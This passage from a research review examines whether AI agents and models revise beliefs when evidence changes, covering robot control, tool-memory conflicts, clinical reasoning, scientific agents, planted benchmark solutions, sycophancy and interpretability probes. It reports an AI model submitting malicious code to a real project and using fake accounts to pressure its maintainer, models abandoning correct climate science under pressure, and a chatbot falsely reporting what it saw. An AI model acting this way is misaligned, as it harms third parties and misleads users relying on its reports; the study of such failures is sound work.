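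RageVLA's training data varied the objects' positions but never their colours or textures. When the objects' appearance changed in LIBERO's longer tasks, RageVLA succeeded only 45% of the time, compared with 92% for π0.5. This fits the prediction, drawn from Beckmann and Queloz's account, that models keep shortcuts wherever those shortcuts work in training. The result also shows that a system can follow the state of the world without much understanding of it. Singh and Kanjilal say that RageVLA does not understand goals outside its training.

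### Robots that write programs or reason first

A language model can also control a robot by writing a program for it. Singh and Kanjilal describe a system called ASPIRE, in which a leading model writes code that can call tools to locate objects and plan movements. The model tests its program on practice layouts and fixes the errors. When the soup moves, the program can look up the new position and adjust. With its strongest language model, ASPIRE came close to full success on the LIBERO-PRO tests that change positions and tasks. However, it used its own layouts and had extra information about depth and the outlines of objects, so its scores are not strictly comparable with RageVLA's. With the two most successful models, writing a program took about an hour and cost $12 to $18 per task.

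A reasoning model can control a robot without the program. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, to control a robot arm. In each round, the model receives the camera images and the arm's position, reasons in writing, and states where the gripper should go next. Ordinary control software then moves the joints. The researchers had the model attempt each task several times from the same starting point, with no demonstrations to copy, and reinforced what it had written in the successful attempts.

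On the original LIBERO tasks, the trained reasoning model succeeded 74.4% of the time, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. The reasoning model did better when the movement had to change. With a new task in a familiar scene, it scored 57.4% and π0.5 scored 0.75%. With the objects' positions swapped, the scores were 57.5% and 20.8%. π0.5 remained ahead when only the wording or the objects' appearance changed, which left the old movement correct.

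The 0.75% comes from LIBERO-PRO's published results and may be low partly because robots received the old instruction. But the reasoning model would still have a large lead over the 26% from the re-evaluation. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from reasoning about a task instead of imitating demonstrations. When they set the model to reason less before each move, its success rate on the original tasks fell from 74.4% to 21.9%.

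The researchers then tested the model on a real two-armed robot, after further training in a second simulator. The trained model completed 18 of 30 trials, and the untrained version completed none. The trained model had never controlled that robot, so it had no stored movements for those scenes. It also chose phenolphthalein over iodine and ethanol to test whether a solution was alkaline, which required stored knowledge of chemistry as well as seeing the bottles. On the original LIBERO tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% with its longest reasoning, slightly better than the trained model, but the researchers did not test it on the altered ones.

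### When a tool and memory disagree

Agents that work with software get most of their observations from tools such as calculators, search engines and test programs. If a researcher moves a bug to another file, a coding agent should change where it looks for the bug. But tools can be wrong, and an agent that follows every output will be misled by the errors.

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, asked seven older models each question twice, first with instructions to use only memory, then only tools. The questions came from standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. The table shows how often the two answers differed and which one was right, as a share of all questions.

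| Model | Answers differed | Tool right | Memory right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 7.2% | 2.7% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5% | 9.1% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 26.9% | 8.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |
| QwQ 32B | 75.4% | 5.6% | 33.4% | 36.4% |

Whether it is better to always follow the tool or always follow memory depends on the model. GPT-4o's answers from the tool and from memory were both correct on another 74.2% of the questions, so it would score 81.4% by always following the tool and 76.9% by always following memory. QwQ would score only 26.7% by always following the tool and 54.5% by always following memory.

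Cheng and colleagues write that a model has to accept a tool's output as it is, but their own figures are a good argument against that rule. They also point out that tools can return false or outdated data and that a model can use the wrong tool or give it the wrong input. Suppose a robe takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. An agent working out the total enters only 2 × 0.5, and the calculator correctly returns 1, but the robe needs 3 bolts. The agent uses its stored knowledge well if it rejects the result because the blue fibre alone is more than 1 bolt, but it is being rigid if it rejects the result just because a different number comes to mind.

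Researchers could use two tests to distinguish good judgement from gullibility and rigidity. In the first, they change the facts and let a working tool report them, and the agent's judgement should follow the new facts. In the second, they corrupt the tool's output without changing the facts, and the agent should check that output another way. Cheng and colleagues tried warning the models about misinformation and giving them extra documents, but neither reliably resolved the conflicts.

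### Diagnoses that stay the same

Doctors have to notice when a detail rules out the usual diagnosis. People who learn one way of solving a problem often keep using it when it no longer works, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. For *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (2025), Kim, Podlasek and colleagues wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to provoke this effect in language models. One describes a patient on blood thinners, which would normally suggest bleeding in the brain, but the patient has no brain. Another involves taking blood pressure from an amputated limb. OpenAI's o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff, which does not exist.

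The best model, DeepSeek-R1, answered 52% of the questions correctly, and five physicians averaged 66%. None of the models is newer than early 2025. The researchers asked each question 15 times and changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, which makes no medical difference. The models' answers were consistent more often than they were correct, so many of the errors recurred across runs.

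Kim and colleagues did not write an ordinary version of each question for comparison, so a wrong answer could also reflect missing knowledge. They tried to prevent this by using only material that a recent medical graduate should know. The questions were hard for people too. On 20 of them, most of the physicians answered wrongly, and DeepSeek-R1 was consistently right on nine of those.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, make the missing comparison and test newer models, though these also now have successors. They built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The second case in each pair keeps most of the patient's story but replaces the decisive symptoms, so the correct diagnosis is a different disease. Four physicians checked 1,500 pairs and found 96% of them sound. The last three columns of the table cover only the pairs in which the model diagnosed the original case correctly.

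| Model | Original case correct | Kept the old diagnosis | Moved to the correct new one | Moved to another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |

These results are poor, but keeping the old diagnosis is not always a sign of rigidity. Chen and colleagues chose original cases in which the two leading diagnoses were almost equally likely. A model that guessed at random between them would get half of the originals right, then keep the old diagnosis half of the time after the case was changed. Running the original cases repeatedly would show how much of the result is guesswork. In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 never took account of the decisive symptom, which is better evidence that it overlooked the change.

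The models could recognise some answers they failed to give. A pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the new diagnosis as correct, so at least one of GPT-5 and Gemini had accepted the right answer for every pair.

Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models are more prone to this effect because they have stronger expectations. GPT-5 and Gemini did keep the old diagnosis more often than most. But all 15 models in the study, strong or weak, moved to the correct new diagnosis in only 16–29% of the pairs where they had got the first diagnosis right. Weaker models often switched from the old diagnosis to another wrong one.

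A stricter procedure helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-32B record the patient's symptoms before settling on a diagnosis, then ask what else it should see if each possible disease were present. Among pairs where it diagnosed the original case correctly, the share in which it moved to the correct new diagnosis rose from 29% to 36%. Adding a memory of solved training cases raised its accuracy on the original cases from 55% to 69%, but that share stayed at about 35%.

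### A real person as the target

In a test in July 2026, with safeguards against cyberattacks off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to put pressure on its maintainer. The UK AI Security Institute says that no harm resulted. For *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute replayed the scenario but changed a morally important fact, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, though when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that attacking would be harmful.

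This could be due to poor grounding, if the model didn't believe the statement or didn't connect it with what it was doing, or to poor values, if it believed the statement and carried on anyway. Its separate answers make simple ignorance unlikely, but they don't show which explanation is right, because a model can have relevant knowledge and fail to use it during a task, much as GPT-5 and Gemini missed diagnoses that at least one of them had accepted.

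Researchers could separate the explanations by also changing a fact about the target that affects only whether the task can succeed. If the model adapts to that fact but not to the presence of a real person, it is using the description but giving too little weight to the person's interests. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also described the scenario as a test more often. They might therefore attack more often in a situation they took to be real.

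## Whether agents change their minds when the evidence contradicts them

In longer tasks, an agent often forms a belief early and then gets a result that contradicts it. The agent can go wrong by keeping a belief that the result has refuted, or by dropping a correct one without evidence against it.

Bayes' rule covers both errors. In terms of odds, for a hypothesis H and new evidence E, it is

odds of H after E = odds of H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

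Suppose an agent estimates an 80% chance that a pump's bearing is sound, or odds of 4 to 1. It then gets a vibration reading that is 20 times as likely from a worn bearing as from a sound one. The odds should fall to 1 to 5, which is about a 17% chance that the bearing is sound. If instead a colleague who objects to every verdict objects to this one, the odds should stay at 4 to 1, because the colleague would have objected whether the bearing was sound or worn.

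### A pen that stayed level

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes videos by the YouTuber FatherPhi. He held a pen level with both hands and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok what would happen if he let go of one end. All three predicted that the free end would swing down. He then let go on live video and held the pen level with one hand. ChatGPT reported, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected," and repeated the claim when he questioned it. Gemini and Grok struggled in similar ways.

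The chatbots could identify the pen's colour and brand, so they were receiving the video. But recognising a colour doesn't require following a movement, and they may have failed to see that the pen stayed level. The video tests can't distinguish a failure of perception from a failure to revise a belief. Tests that present the contrary evidence as text or numbers are better for studying belief revision.

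### Agents in the laboratory

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. In four of the domains, the agent mainly carries out a procedure: simulating molecules, building models of catalyst surfaces, training a program to predict the properties of materials, or operating an atomic force microscope. In a fifth, it plans how to make a target molecule from chemicals it can buy. In the other three, it has to form and test hypotheses to identify the metal ions in a solution, the wiring of a hidden network of resistors, or an unknown molecule from its spectra.

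The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The newest dates from September 2025, and later models outperform all three. Each ran in two scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes out its reasoning along with its tool requests. In the other, it makes its requests in a structured format that the software can read directly.

The best agents scored nearly full marks on guided simulation and surface-building tasks. But even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the molecule and ion tasks.

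To find out how the agents reasoned, the researchers analysed 626 ReAct traces in three stages:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read short, overlapping stretches of each trace and labelled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements and so on.
2. It then drew arrows between related steps. An arrow could show, for example, that a test produced some evidence, that the evidence informed or contradicted a hypothesis, or that one hypothesis replaced another.
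3. The researchers searched the resulting graphs for set patterns. A hypothesis with no arrow to a test counted as an untested claim, and evidence that informed nothing later counted as ignored.

The table gives the share of traces that contained each pattern. The figures for individual models are averages across the tasks.

| Pattern | All traces | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
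| Some evidence ignored | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A claim left untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| A belief revised after a refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| No belief revised at all | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| One hypothesis checked by several tests | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that an unknown molecule was a certain isopropyl ester. It simulated that compound's spectrum and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum had a signal from three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then attributed the mismatch to errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

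The agents treated evidence in much the same way whatever the task required. They ignored some evidence in 82% of traces from the procedural domains and 60% of traces from the domains that depend on testing hypotheses. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that even when such agents get correct results, the process that produced those results can't justify them.

### What the percentages count

The 68% is the share of traces in which an agent ignored at least one piece of evidence, so it depends on how much evidence the agent collected. If an agent ignores each piece with probability p, the chance that it ignores at least one of n pieces is

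1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 5% chance of ignoring each piece of evidence, independently of the others, it has a 68% chance of ignoring at least one piece in a trace with 22. An agent that used 95% of its evidence could therefore produce the headline figure. The differences between models also suggest that the measure penalises thorough agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored some evidence in more traces than the other two models, but it also performed best, made more tool calls and revised its beliefs most often after a refutation.

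The 26% has a similar weakness, because it is a share of all traces, including any in which no result contradicted the agent's hypothesis. A better measure would be the share of refuted hypotheses that agents revised. The study's closest measure is the share of traces in which the agent left a contradiction unresolved, which was 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24% for GPT-4o and 8% for gpt-oss-120b. This is a serious failing, but these shares are much lower than 68%.

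One of the three models under test also did the labelling. Three experts checked its labels on 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them, slightly more than they agreed with one another. But the main findings depend on missing arrows, and the researchers had told the model to leave out any arrow it was unsure of. The experts' agreement about the arrows it drew doesn't show how many it missed.

In two of the study's own examples, agents responded to evidence even though the analysis counts them as failing to. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a list of 20 possible structures that included the correct one. The analysis counts the list as ignored, but the agent wrote that it would focus on the structures with a methyl ester group, and its next guess had that group. In the second, GPT-4o mistook a folder for a file, which the analysis counts as a belief it never revised. But by the time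 of a later error, its script pointed to a file inside the folder, so the agent had changed what it did without saying that it had changed its mind.

Written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what produced a decision. Science News reports that the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares the problem to a fitness trainer giving instructions over the phone, whose client can make the noises of exercise and claim to have finished the crunches without doing any. A model might likewise produce the text of reasoning without reasoning, and evidence it never mentions might still affect what it does. An alteration test would avoid this difficulty by changing one result partway through a task and checking whether the agent's next action changes.

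### Starting from another agent's work

Ríos-García and colleagues also estimated what determines success. Of the variation that their statistical model explained, the reasoning ability of the underlying language model accounted for 41.4%, the task and its difficulty for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. They infer that better scaffolds alone can't fix the agents' reasoning. But both of their scaffolds were simple loops that differed mainly in how the model wrote its requests, so the small difference between them is weak evidence about scaffolds that make an agent keep track of its hypotheses.

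In a further experiment, the researchers gave agents part of an earlier run to continue. They ran every task 15 times and stored the successful and failed traces. Then they replayed either the first one or two steps of a trace, or all but the last one or two, before the agent took over.

On procedural tasks such as training a predictive program, starting with one or two successful steps raised the agents' success rate. On the molecule, ion and synthesis tasks, agents improved only when they started almost at the end, with little left to work out. Ríos-García and colleagues take this as a sign that good examples don't fix the agents' reasoning. However, they report only success rates for this experiment, which don't show how the agents treated evidence.

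On the procedural tasks, agents that continued from the start of a failed attempt succeeded at close to their usual rate. This is modest evidence that agents can abandon a wrong approach, because they would have done worse if they never could.

### The solution in the folder

Engländer and colleagues measured what agents did rather than what they wrote. Their method, *solution injection*, puts the complete solution to a task where the agent is likely to come across it. They used three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, agents complete tasks by typing commands, and in SWE-Bench Verified, they fix real software bugs. For both, the researchers put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, agents handle emails, calendars and other everyday business through simulated apps. There, the researchers added a command with the description "returns the complete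 solution to this task" in its documentation.

A run counts as a *discovery* if the file or command appears in the output the agent receives, and as an *interaction* if the agent then issues a command that refers to it, for instance to open the file. The researchers ran each task n = 10 times. If c of those runs were interactions, the chance that a random selection of k runs includes at least one is

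1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. When k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n. An agent that opened the file in 4 of its 10 runs has an interaction rate of 40% for k = 1 and 67% for k = 2. The formula for discovery is the same.

The table shows single-run rates for gpt-oss-120b with its longest reasoning.

| Benchmark | Discovery | Interaction | Success without the solution | Success with it |
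|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

GLM-4.7 and a specially trained version of Cohere's Command A Reasoning showed the same gap. None of these is among today's leading models. On Terminal-Bench, the user had asked the agents to investigate every file they found, so in ignoring the file they also ignored the user's request.

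How much the model reasoned was one of three things that affected how often agents followed up what they found. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b interacted with 18% of the solutions it discovered at its lowest reasoning setting and 46% at its highest, but on AppWorld the rate stayed near zero at every setting.

The agent's tools mattered too. Adding a file editor to an agent that had only a command line reduced interaction on SWE-Bench Verified from 17.4% to 11.3% in one scaffold and from 16.0% to 8.4% in another. Engländer and colleagues suspect that a dedicated editor triggers a learned routine of editing straight away instead of looking around first. But the editor also raised success, from 47% to 51% in one scaffold and from 12% to 49% in the other. This counts against their claim that whatever makes agents more curious also makes them better at ordinary tasks. The claim fits their results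 for prompts much better, since the prompt that led to the most interactions also gave the highest success on the unmodified Terminal-Bench.

Narrow training made the model less likely to use a planted solution. The researchers trained one copy of Command A Reasoning on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both on AppWorld. The narrowly trained copy used the planted solution in 3.7% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the broadly trained copy. Without a planted solution, the narrowly trained copy solved more tasks on a single attempt (43.8% to 34.7%) but slightly fewer when given ten attempts (62.0% to 64.3%), which suggests that it kept trying the same approach.

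Engländer and colleagues suspect that ordinary training examples teach agents to look only for what they expect, because the tool outputs in those examples nearly always fit the plan. They tried three kinds of training to correct this, including one in which files disappeared partway through a task and later came back, but none raised the interaction rate.

### Whether using the solution looks like cheating

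An agent may have a good reason not to use a ready-made answer, because developers don't want models to pass tests by exploiting leaked answers. If agents avoided the file for that reason, the low interaction rates would be a sign of good judgement.

To check whether agents were deliberately avoiding the solutions they discovered, the researchers had GLM-4.7 read the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each discovery that the agent didn't follow up. It found no agent that suspected a trap. On SWE-Bench Verified, agents didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b didn't mention it in 50% of them, mentioned it without acting on it in 45%, and stated a preference for its own approach in 5%.

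The classification had no category for agents that wrote that using the answer key would be cheating. Such agents would probably have been counted among those that preferred their own approach, which were never more than 5%. But a model could also have learned in training to ignore answer keys without writing anything about them, and reading its reasoning would not reveal that.

Other results make this less likely. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers renamed the file from solution.sh to README.md, the usual name for a project's introduction. Agents interacted with it in 37.5% of runs, almost exactly as often as under the original name, although a README doesn't look like an answer key. In another version, after an agent discovered the file, the researchers asked the agent to reflect on whether anything it had observed could be relevant. This didn't give permission to use the file, but the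 interaction rate rose from 37% to 53%. When the task told agents to find the file and run it, they did so in 95% of runs.

Most of the agents that ignored the solution seem to have missed its relevance rather than chosen not to cheat. Researchers could test this better with a hint that is clearly fair to use, such as a colleague's note naming the faulty function, and compare how often agents follow it up.

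### Keeping a record of beliefs

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, trace these failures to how agents are designed. A model's weights stay the same during a task, so an observation changes the text that the model reads but not how it turns text into predictions. They want an agent to keep a model of its surroundings, correct that model as results come in, choose experiments based on what it could learn from them, and retain what it learns after the original observations are no longer in the text.

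An agent with fixed weights can still change its mind, because a contrary result in its history can change what it does next. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a model can do some of this learning from the text it is reading. Requiring an agent to record its beliefs lets people check whether it revised them, and reminds the agent what the evidence has ruled out.

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a registry in which an agent enters each hypothesis with a probability that it is true. The agent can change that probability only by attaching a piece of evidence and certifying that the evidence is sound. The software accepts a verdict of "supported" only if the probability is 0.8 or above, and "refuted" only if it is 0.2 or below.

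In one run, a hypothesis entered the registry with a probability of 0.35, and the agent refuted it after a piece of evidence had lowered that to 0.16. The odds fell from 0.54 to 0.19, so by Bayes' rule the agent had in effect treated the result as 2.8 times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. Someone checking the work can ask whether the result justified that ratio, which is hard to do when the belief is stated only somewhere in pages of reasoning.

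The researchers used GPT-5.5 to study which crystal structures a simulation program favours for different compounds. They compared three runs in which the agent used the registry with three in which it made and revised a plan. In the planning runs, 83% of the steps the researchers classified were tests, and none were explicit changes of belief. In the runs with the registry, 78% of the transitions from evidence led to a change of belief.

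Part of this difference comes from the study's design, because only one agent had a tool for recording beliefs. The planning agent could have changed its mind without stating a probability. The agent with this tool also judged its own evidence, and no hypothesis that it initially gave a probability above 0.7 ever fell below 0.5. As Takahara and Mizoguchi point out, it may have been right about all of these hypotheses, or it may not have tested them severely enough. The study doesn't compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions.

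Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, do compare accuracy. Their scaffold, EpiCompass, requires hypotheses that a computer can run. After every experiment, it reruns each recorded hypothesis on all the results so far and marks whether each result supports it, conflicts with it or has no bearing on it. The model then divides its belief among the hypotheses. To propose a new hypothesis, the model drafts four candidates and selects one. When the model first submits an answer, the scaffold shows it the whole record and lets it reconsider.

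One of their benchmarks, NewtonBench, asks agents to discover physical laws that differ from the real ones. An agent might choose two masses and a distance, measure the force between them, and work out an altered law of gravitation. A model that recites the textbook law will be wrong. EpiCompass raised the rate at which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite found the correct law from 46.6% in a plain ReAct loop to 60.9%, and raised the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate from 37.7% to 53.0%. These gains show that a scaffold can matter much more than Ríos-García and colleagues' 1.5% suggests.

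The researchers also counted runs in which the agent recognised that a result conflicted with its hypothesis but did not revise its belief. EpiCompass reduced these from 15.7% to 9.5% of runs on NewtonBench with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claims unsupported by the agent's own data fell from 25.1% to 19.8%. Both errors remained common even when the agent had the record.

Much of the improvement on NewtonBench came from drafting several hypotheses rather than from tracking beliefs. When Yu and colleagues removed the belief updates, accuracy fell by only 3 points, from 60.9% to 57.7%. Tracking beliefs helped much more on a benchmark about the rates of enzyme reactions, where the same change reduced accuracy by 11 points, from 79.0% to 67.9%.

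*Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that use experience from earlier tasks, both raw histories of what happened and condensed lessons. When the researchers tampered with the raw histories, the agents' behaviour changed. But the agents often ignored or misread the condensed lessons, even when they had no other experience to draw on. An agent that writes "check the file path first" after a failure may therefore repeat the mistake, though it might have avoided it by rereading the failed attempt. Developers who want agents to learn from their records may have to keep the original results as well as the conclusions.

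### Giving way too easily

Models can also abandon correct beliefs without good reason. UNESCO and University College London tested this in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, which they presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Global Issues (*AI gets climate science right*, 2026) reports that they tested up to 33 leading models in 13 languages. Kitson (*UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*, 2026) reports that models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly but frequently gave up established science when users disagreed.

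*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a test in which researchers challenged climate answers that 15 models had got right. The researchers disagreed, posed as experts, or argued with invented evidence. All 15 models gave up a significant share of their correct answers, mostly at the first objection. They did not necessarily give way on every answer, although the IBTimes UK headline *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) might suggest they did.

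Invented evidence sways models more than a bare objection does, and it should, because a bare objection carries much less information. If a user reports measurements that the model can't check, it may be reasonable for the model to lower its confidence. But suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer, and users object to 20% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. A bare objection is then three times as likely when the answer is wrong, so it cuts the odds that the answer is right from 9:1 to 3:1. The model should lower its confidence to 75% and keep its answer. Models that gave up established climate science at the first objection reacted far more strongly than this.

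The published results don't show which models gave in to pressure most. Illingworth notes that the report names only two of the 15 models and gives no separate scores, so he ran a small test himself. In 27 conversations about three false climate claims, he put the same kinds of pressure on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. None of them changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by stating that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, and in four of those five it did so after he said he was a climate scientist. Nine conversations per chatbot are weak evidence about how the three compare, but they show that some widely available systems can keep to a correct answer under pressure.

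Sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with the user, extends beyond factual questions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when the actions involved deception or lawbreaking. The study measured approval rather than changes of mind, but sycophancy about facts and about actions are both what one would expect if training rewards models for answers that users like.

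Training may teach models to give a user's message more weight than a tool's output, which could explain why they ignore test results but give in to users. Engländer and colleagues' results offer some support for this. gpt-oss-120b solved 76% of Terminal-Bench tasks when the solution was in the user's request, compared with 56% when it was in a file in the folder. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the request displayed the whole solution, while the agent had to open the file to see it. A cleaner experiment would compare how often the agent changes its verdict when the same correction appears in a tool's output and when it appears in a user's message.

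Researchers also need to test whether models correct wrong answers when users present sound evidence. A model that never changed its answers would score perfectly when users attack correct climate science, but it would fail this test.

### Newer models as researchers

More capable models seem better at following through on their hypotheses. Takahara and Mizoguchi gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1 one of their crystal-structure tasks, with the registry. GPT-5.5 settled or deliberately shelved every hypothesis it proposed, while GPT-5.4 mini left 36% of its hypotheses open on average. In one run, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran computations but never attached the results to any of them. Each model had only three runs, and an agent may still settle a hypothesis wrongly.

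A newer model isn't always better at discovering something unfamiliar. In the plain ReAct loop that Yu and colleagues used for comparison, Gemini 3.7 Flash found the correct law for the enzyme reactions 87.7% of the time, compared with 64.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On NewtonBench's altered physical laws, the newer model did worse, at 37.7% against 46.6% for the older one.

One possible reason is that the newer model's knowledge of the real laws interfered, but the scores alone can't show this. Researchers could check by counting how many of its wrong answers were the textbook law.

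Agents also have problems with evidence outside such benchmarks. Yu and colleagues cite several studies in which agents working on real research tasks overstated their conclusions, stuck to familiar assumptions, and changed direction without following up on what they had started.

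## Whether agents hold an inner model of the world and act on it

An agent that keeps a diagnosis after a test has ruled it out may have failed to register the result, or may have registered it but based its diagnosis on something else. Its behaviour looks the same either way, so researchers also examine what happens inside the model between reading the case and giving a diagnosis.

### How a probe works

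A language model processes text in layers, and researchers call the vectors that it computes at each layer its activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from them. To find out whether a model registers that a bearing is worn, a researcher would:

1. Give the model many inspection reports, some about worn bearings and some about sound ones.
2. Record the activations at one layer.
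3. Train the probe to predict from the activations which reports describe worn bearings.
4. Check its predictions on reports left out of the training.

The usual probe is linear, which means that it works from a weighted sum:

P(worn | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations. The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight from w, sums the results and adds b. The function σ turns the total into a probability.

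If the probe does well on new reports, the activations contain information that predicts wear, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, explains that the probe may have found something that merely tends to accompany the fact. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical categories, which may in effect recognise individual words and use the fact that most of them are nouns or verbs. A complex probe can also find patterns in noise, or learn to do the task itself. As a safeguard, some researchers compare the probe's score with its score on a control task with arbitrary labels.

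Even when the probe reads the right fact, later layers may not use it. Suppose an agent's activations were just two numbers. The first rises with the pump's vibration, but later layers use only the second, which doesn't depend on the vibration. A probe could read the vibration perfectly from the first number, yet the agent's verdict would be the same whatever the vibration was.

### Changing the activations

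To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers intervene. They change the activations while the model is running and watch the output. They can erase what a probe has found, copy in activations from a different case (patching), or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering):

h′ = h + αd

The vector d is the direction of the push and α is its strength. In the two-number example, adding (5, 0) would raise the probe's reading without changing the verdict, while adding (0, 5) could change the verdict but not the reading.

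In real models, probes can miss information that affects the output and find information that doesn't. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations for the objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the objects' activations, but patching them no longer affected the answer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) often found that a probe could tell which broader category a concept belonged to in the language model Qwen3 14B, but that changing the activations along the directions the probe had identified had only a weak effect on the model's words. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that erased what probes had found. It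 found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

Interventions can be misleading too. Patching shows that some activations affect the answer, but not what information they carry. A large change to the activations may also put the model in a state it never reaches on its own. Anthropic's experiment with the Golden Gate Bridge feature made this kind of change, so it is weaker evidence of what the feature does at ordinary levels.

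*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) traces much of this research to the Othello experiments, in which editing a small model's internal record of the board changed its moves. Kenneth Li and colleagues found the record in 2023, and Neel Nanda and colleagues then showed that a linear probe could read it. The effect of the edits is good evidence that such models learn more than which moves tend to follow which.

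### Directions without a map

A model can also give accurate answers while its picture of the world is badly wrong. In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to give turn-by-turn directions in New York City. A driver with a good map could find a way around closed streets, but MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) reports that accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67% when the researchers closed 1% of the streets.

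The researchers also reconstructed the map that the models' directions implied. It contained hundreds of streets that don't exist, some with impossible orientations and some passing above other streets.

The tests checked whether a model predicted the same possible continuations for two routes to the same intersection, and whether it distinguished routes that ended at different intersections. None of the navigation models did well. One of the Othello models passed, and it had been trained on random games. Random games include bad moves that champions avoid, so they may reveal more of the rules. The robots that reached for the soup's old position had a similar problem, because the demonstrations they learned from hardly varied.

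### What a model assumes when it learns something new

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces another test, the *inductive bias probe*. It examines how a model generalises from a few examples of a new task, whereas an ordinary probe reads the model's activations. Many different rules can fit the same few examples, and a model's inductive bias is its tendency to settle on some of those rules rather than others. A model that has learned how Othello works should favour rules that depend on the board.

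For a world with a limited number of states, the test works like this:

1. The researchers choose the world model they want to test for. In Othello, the state is the position on the board.
2. They label each state 0 or 1 at random, so that any two lists of moves that lead to the same board get the same label.
3. They train a copy of the model on 100 examples of this labelling.
4. They record the copy's predictions for other lists of moves.
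5. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels and compare the predictions.

Two scores summarise the comparison. Before rescaling, they are

R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

A model that gave every input the same label would have a perfect R but a D of zero. The rescaled scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

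All the Othello models learned from 20 million games, and about 90% of their preferred moves were legal. But training gave the transformer no advantage on new tasks about the board. It scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike (R) and 0.62 for telling different boards apart (D), while an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. In the other four designs, training raised R but lowered D.

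Vafa and colleagues think the models group boards by which moves are legal next. When they trained one to draw the board, it often made mistakes, but the legal moves on its faulty board frequently matched those on the real one. The model had recovered "enough of" the board for the task it was trained on. This is compatible with the earlier edits, because a model may use a record of the board to choose moves without relying on the whole board when it learns something else.

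### A nonsensical law of gravity

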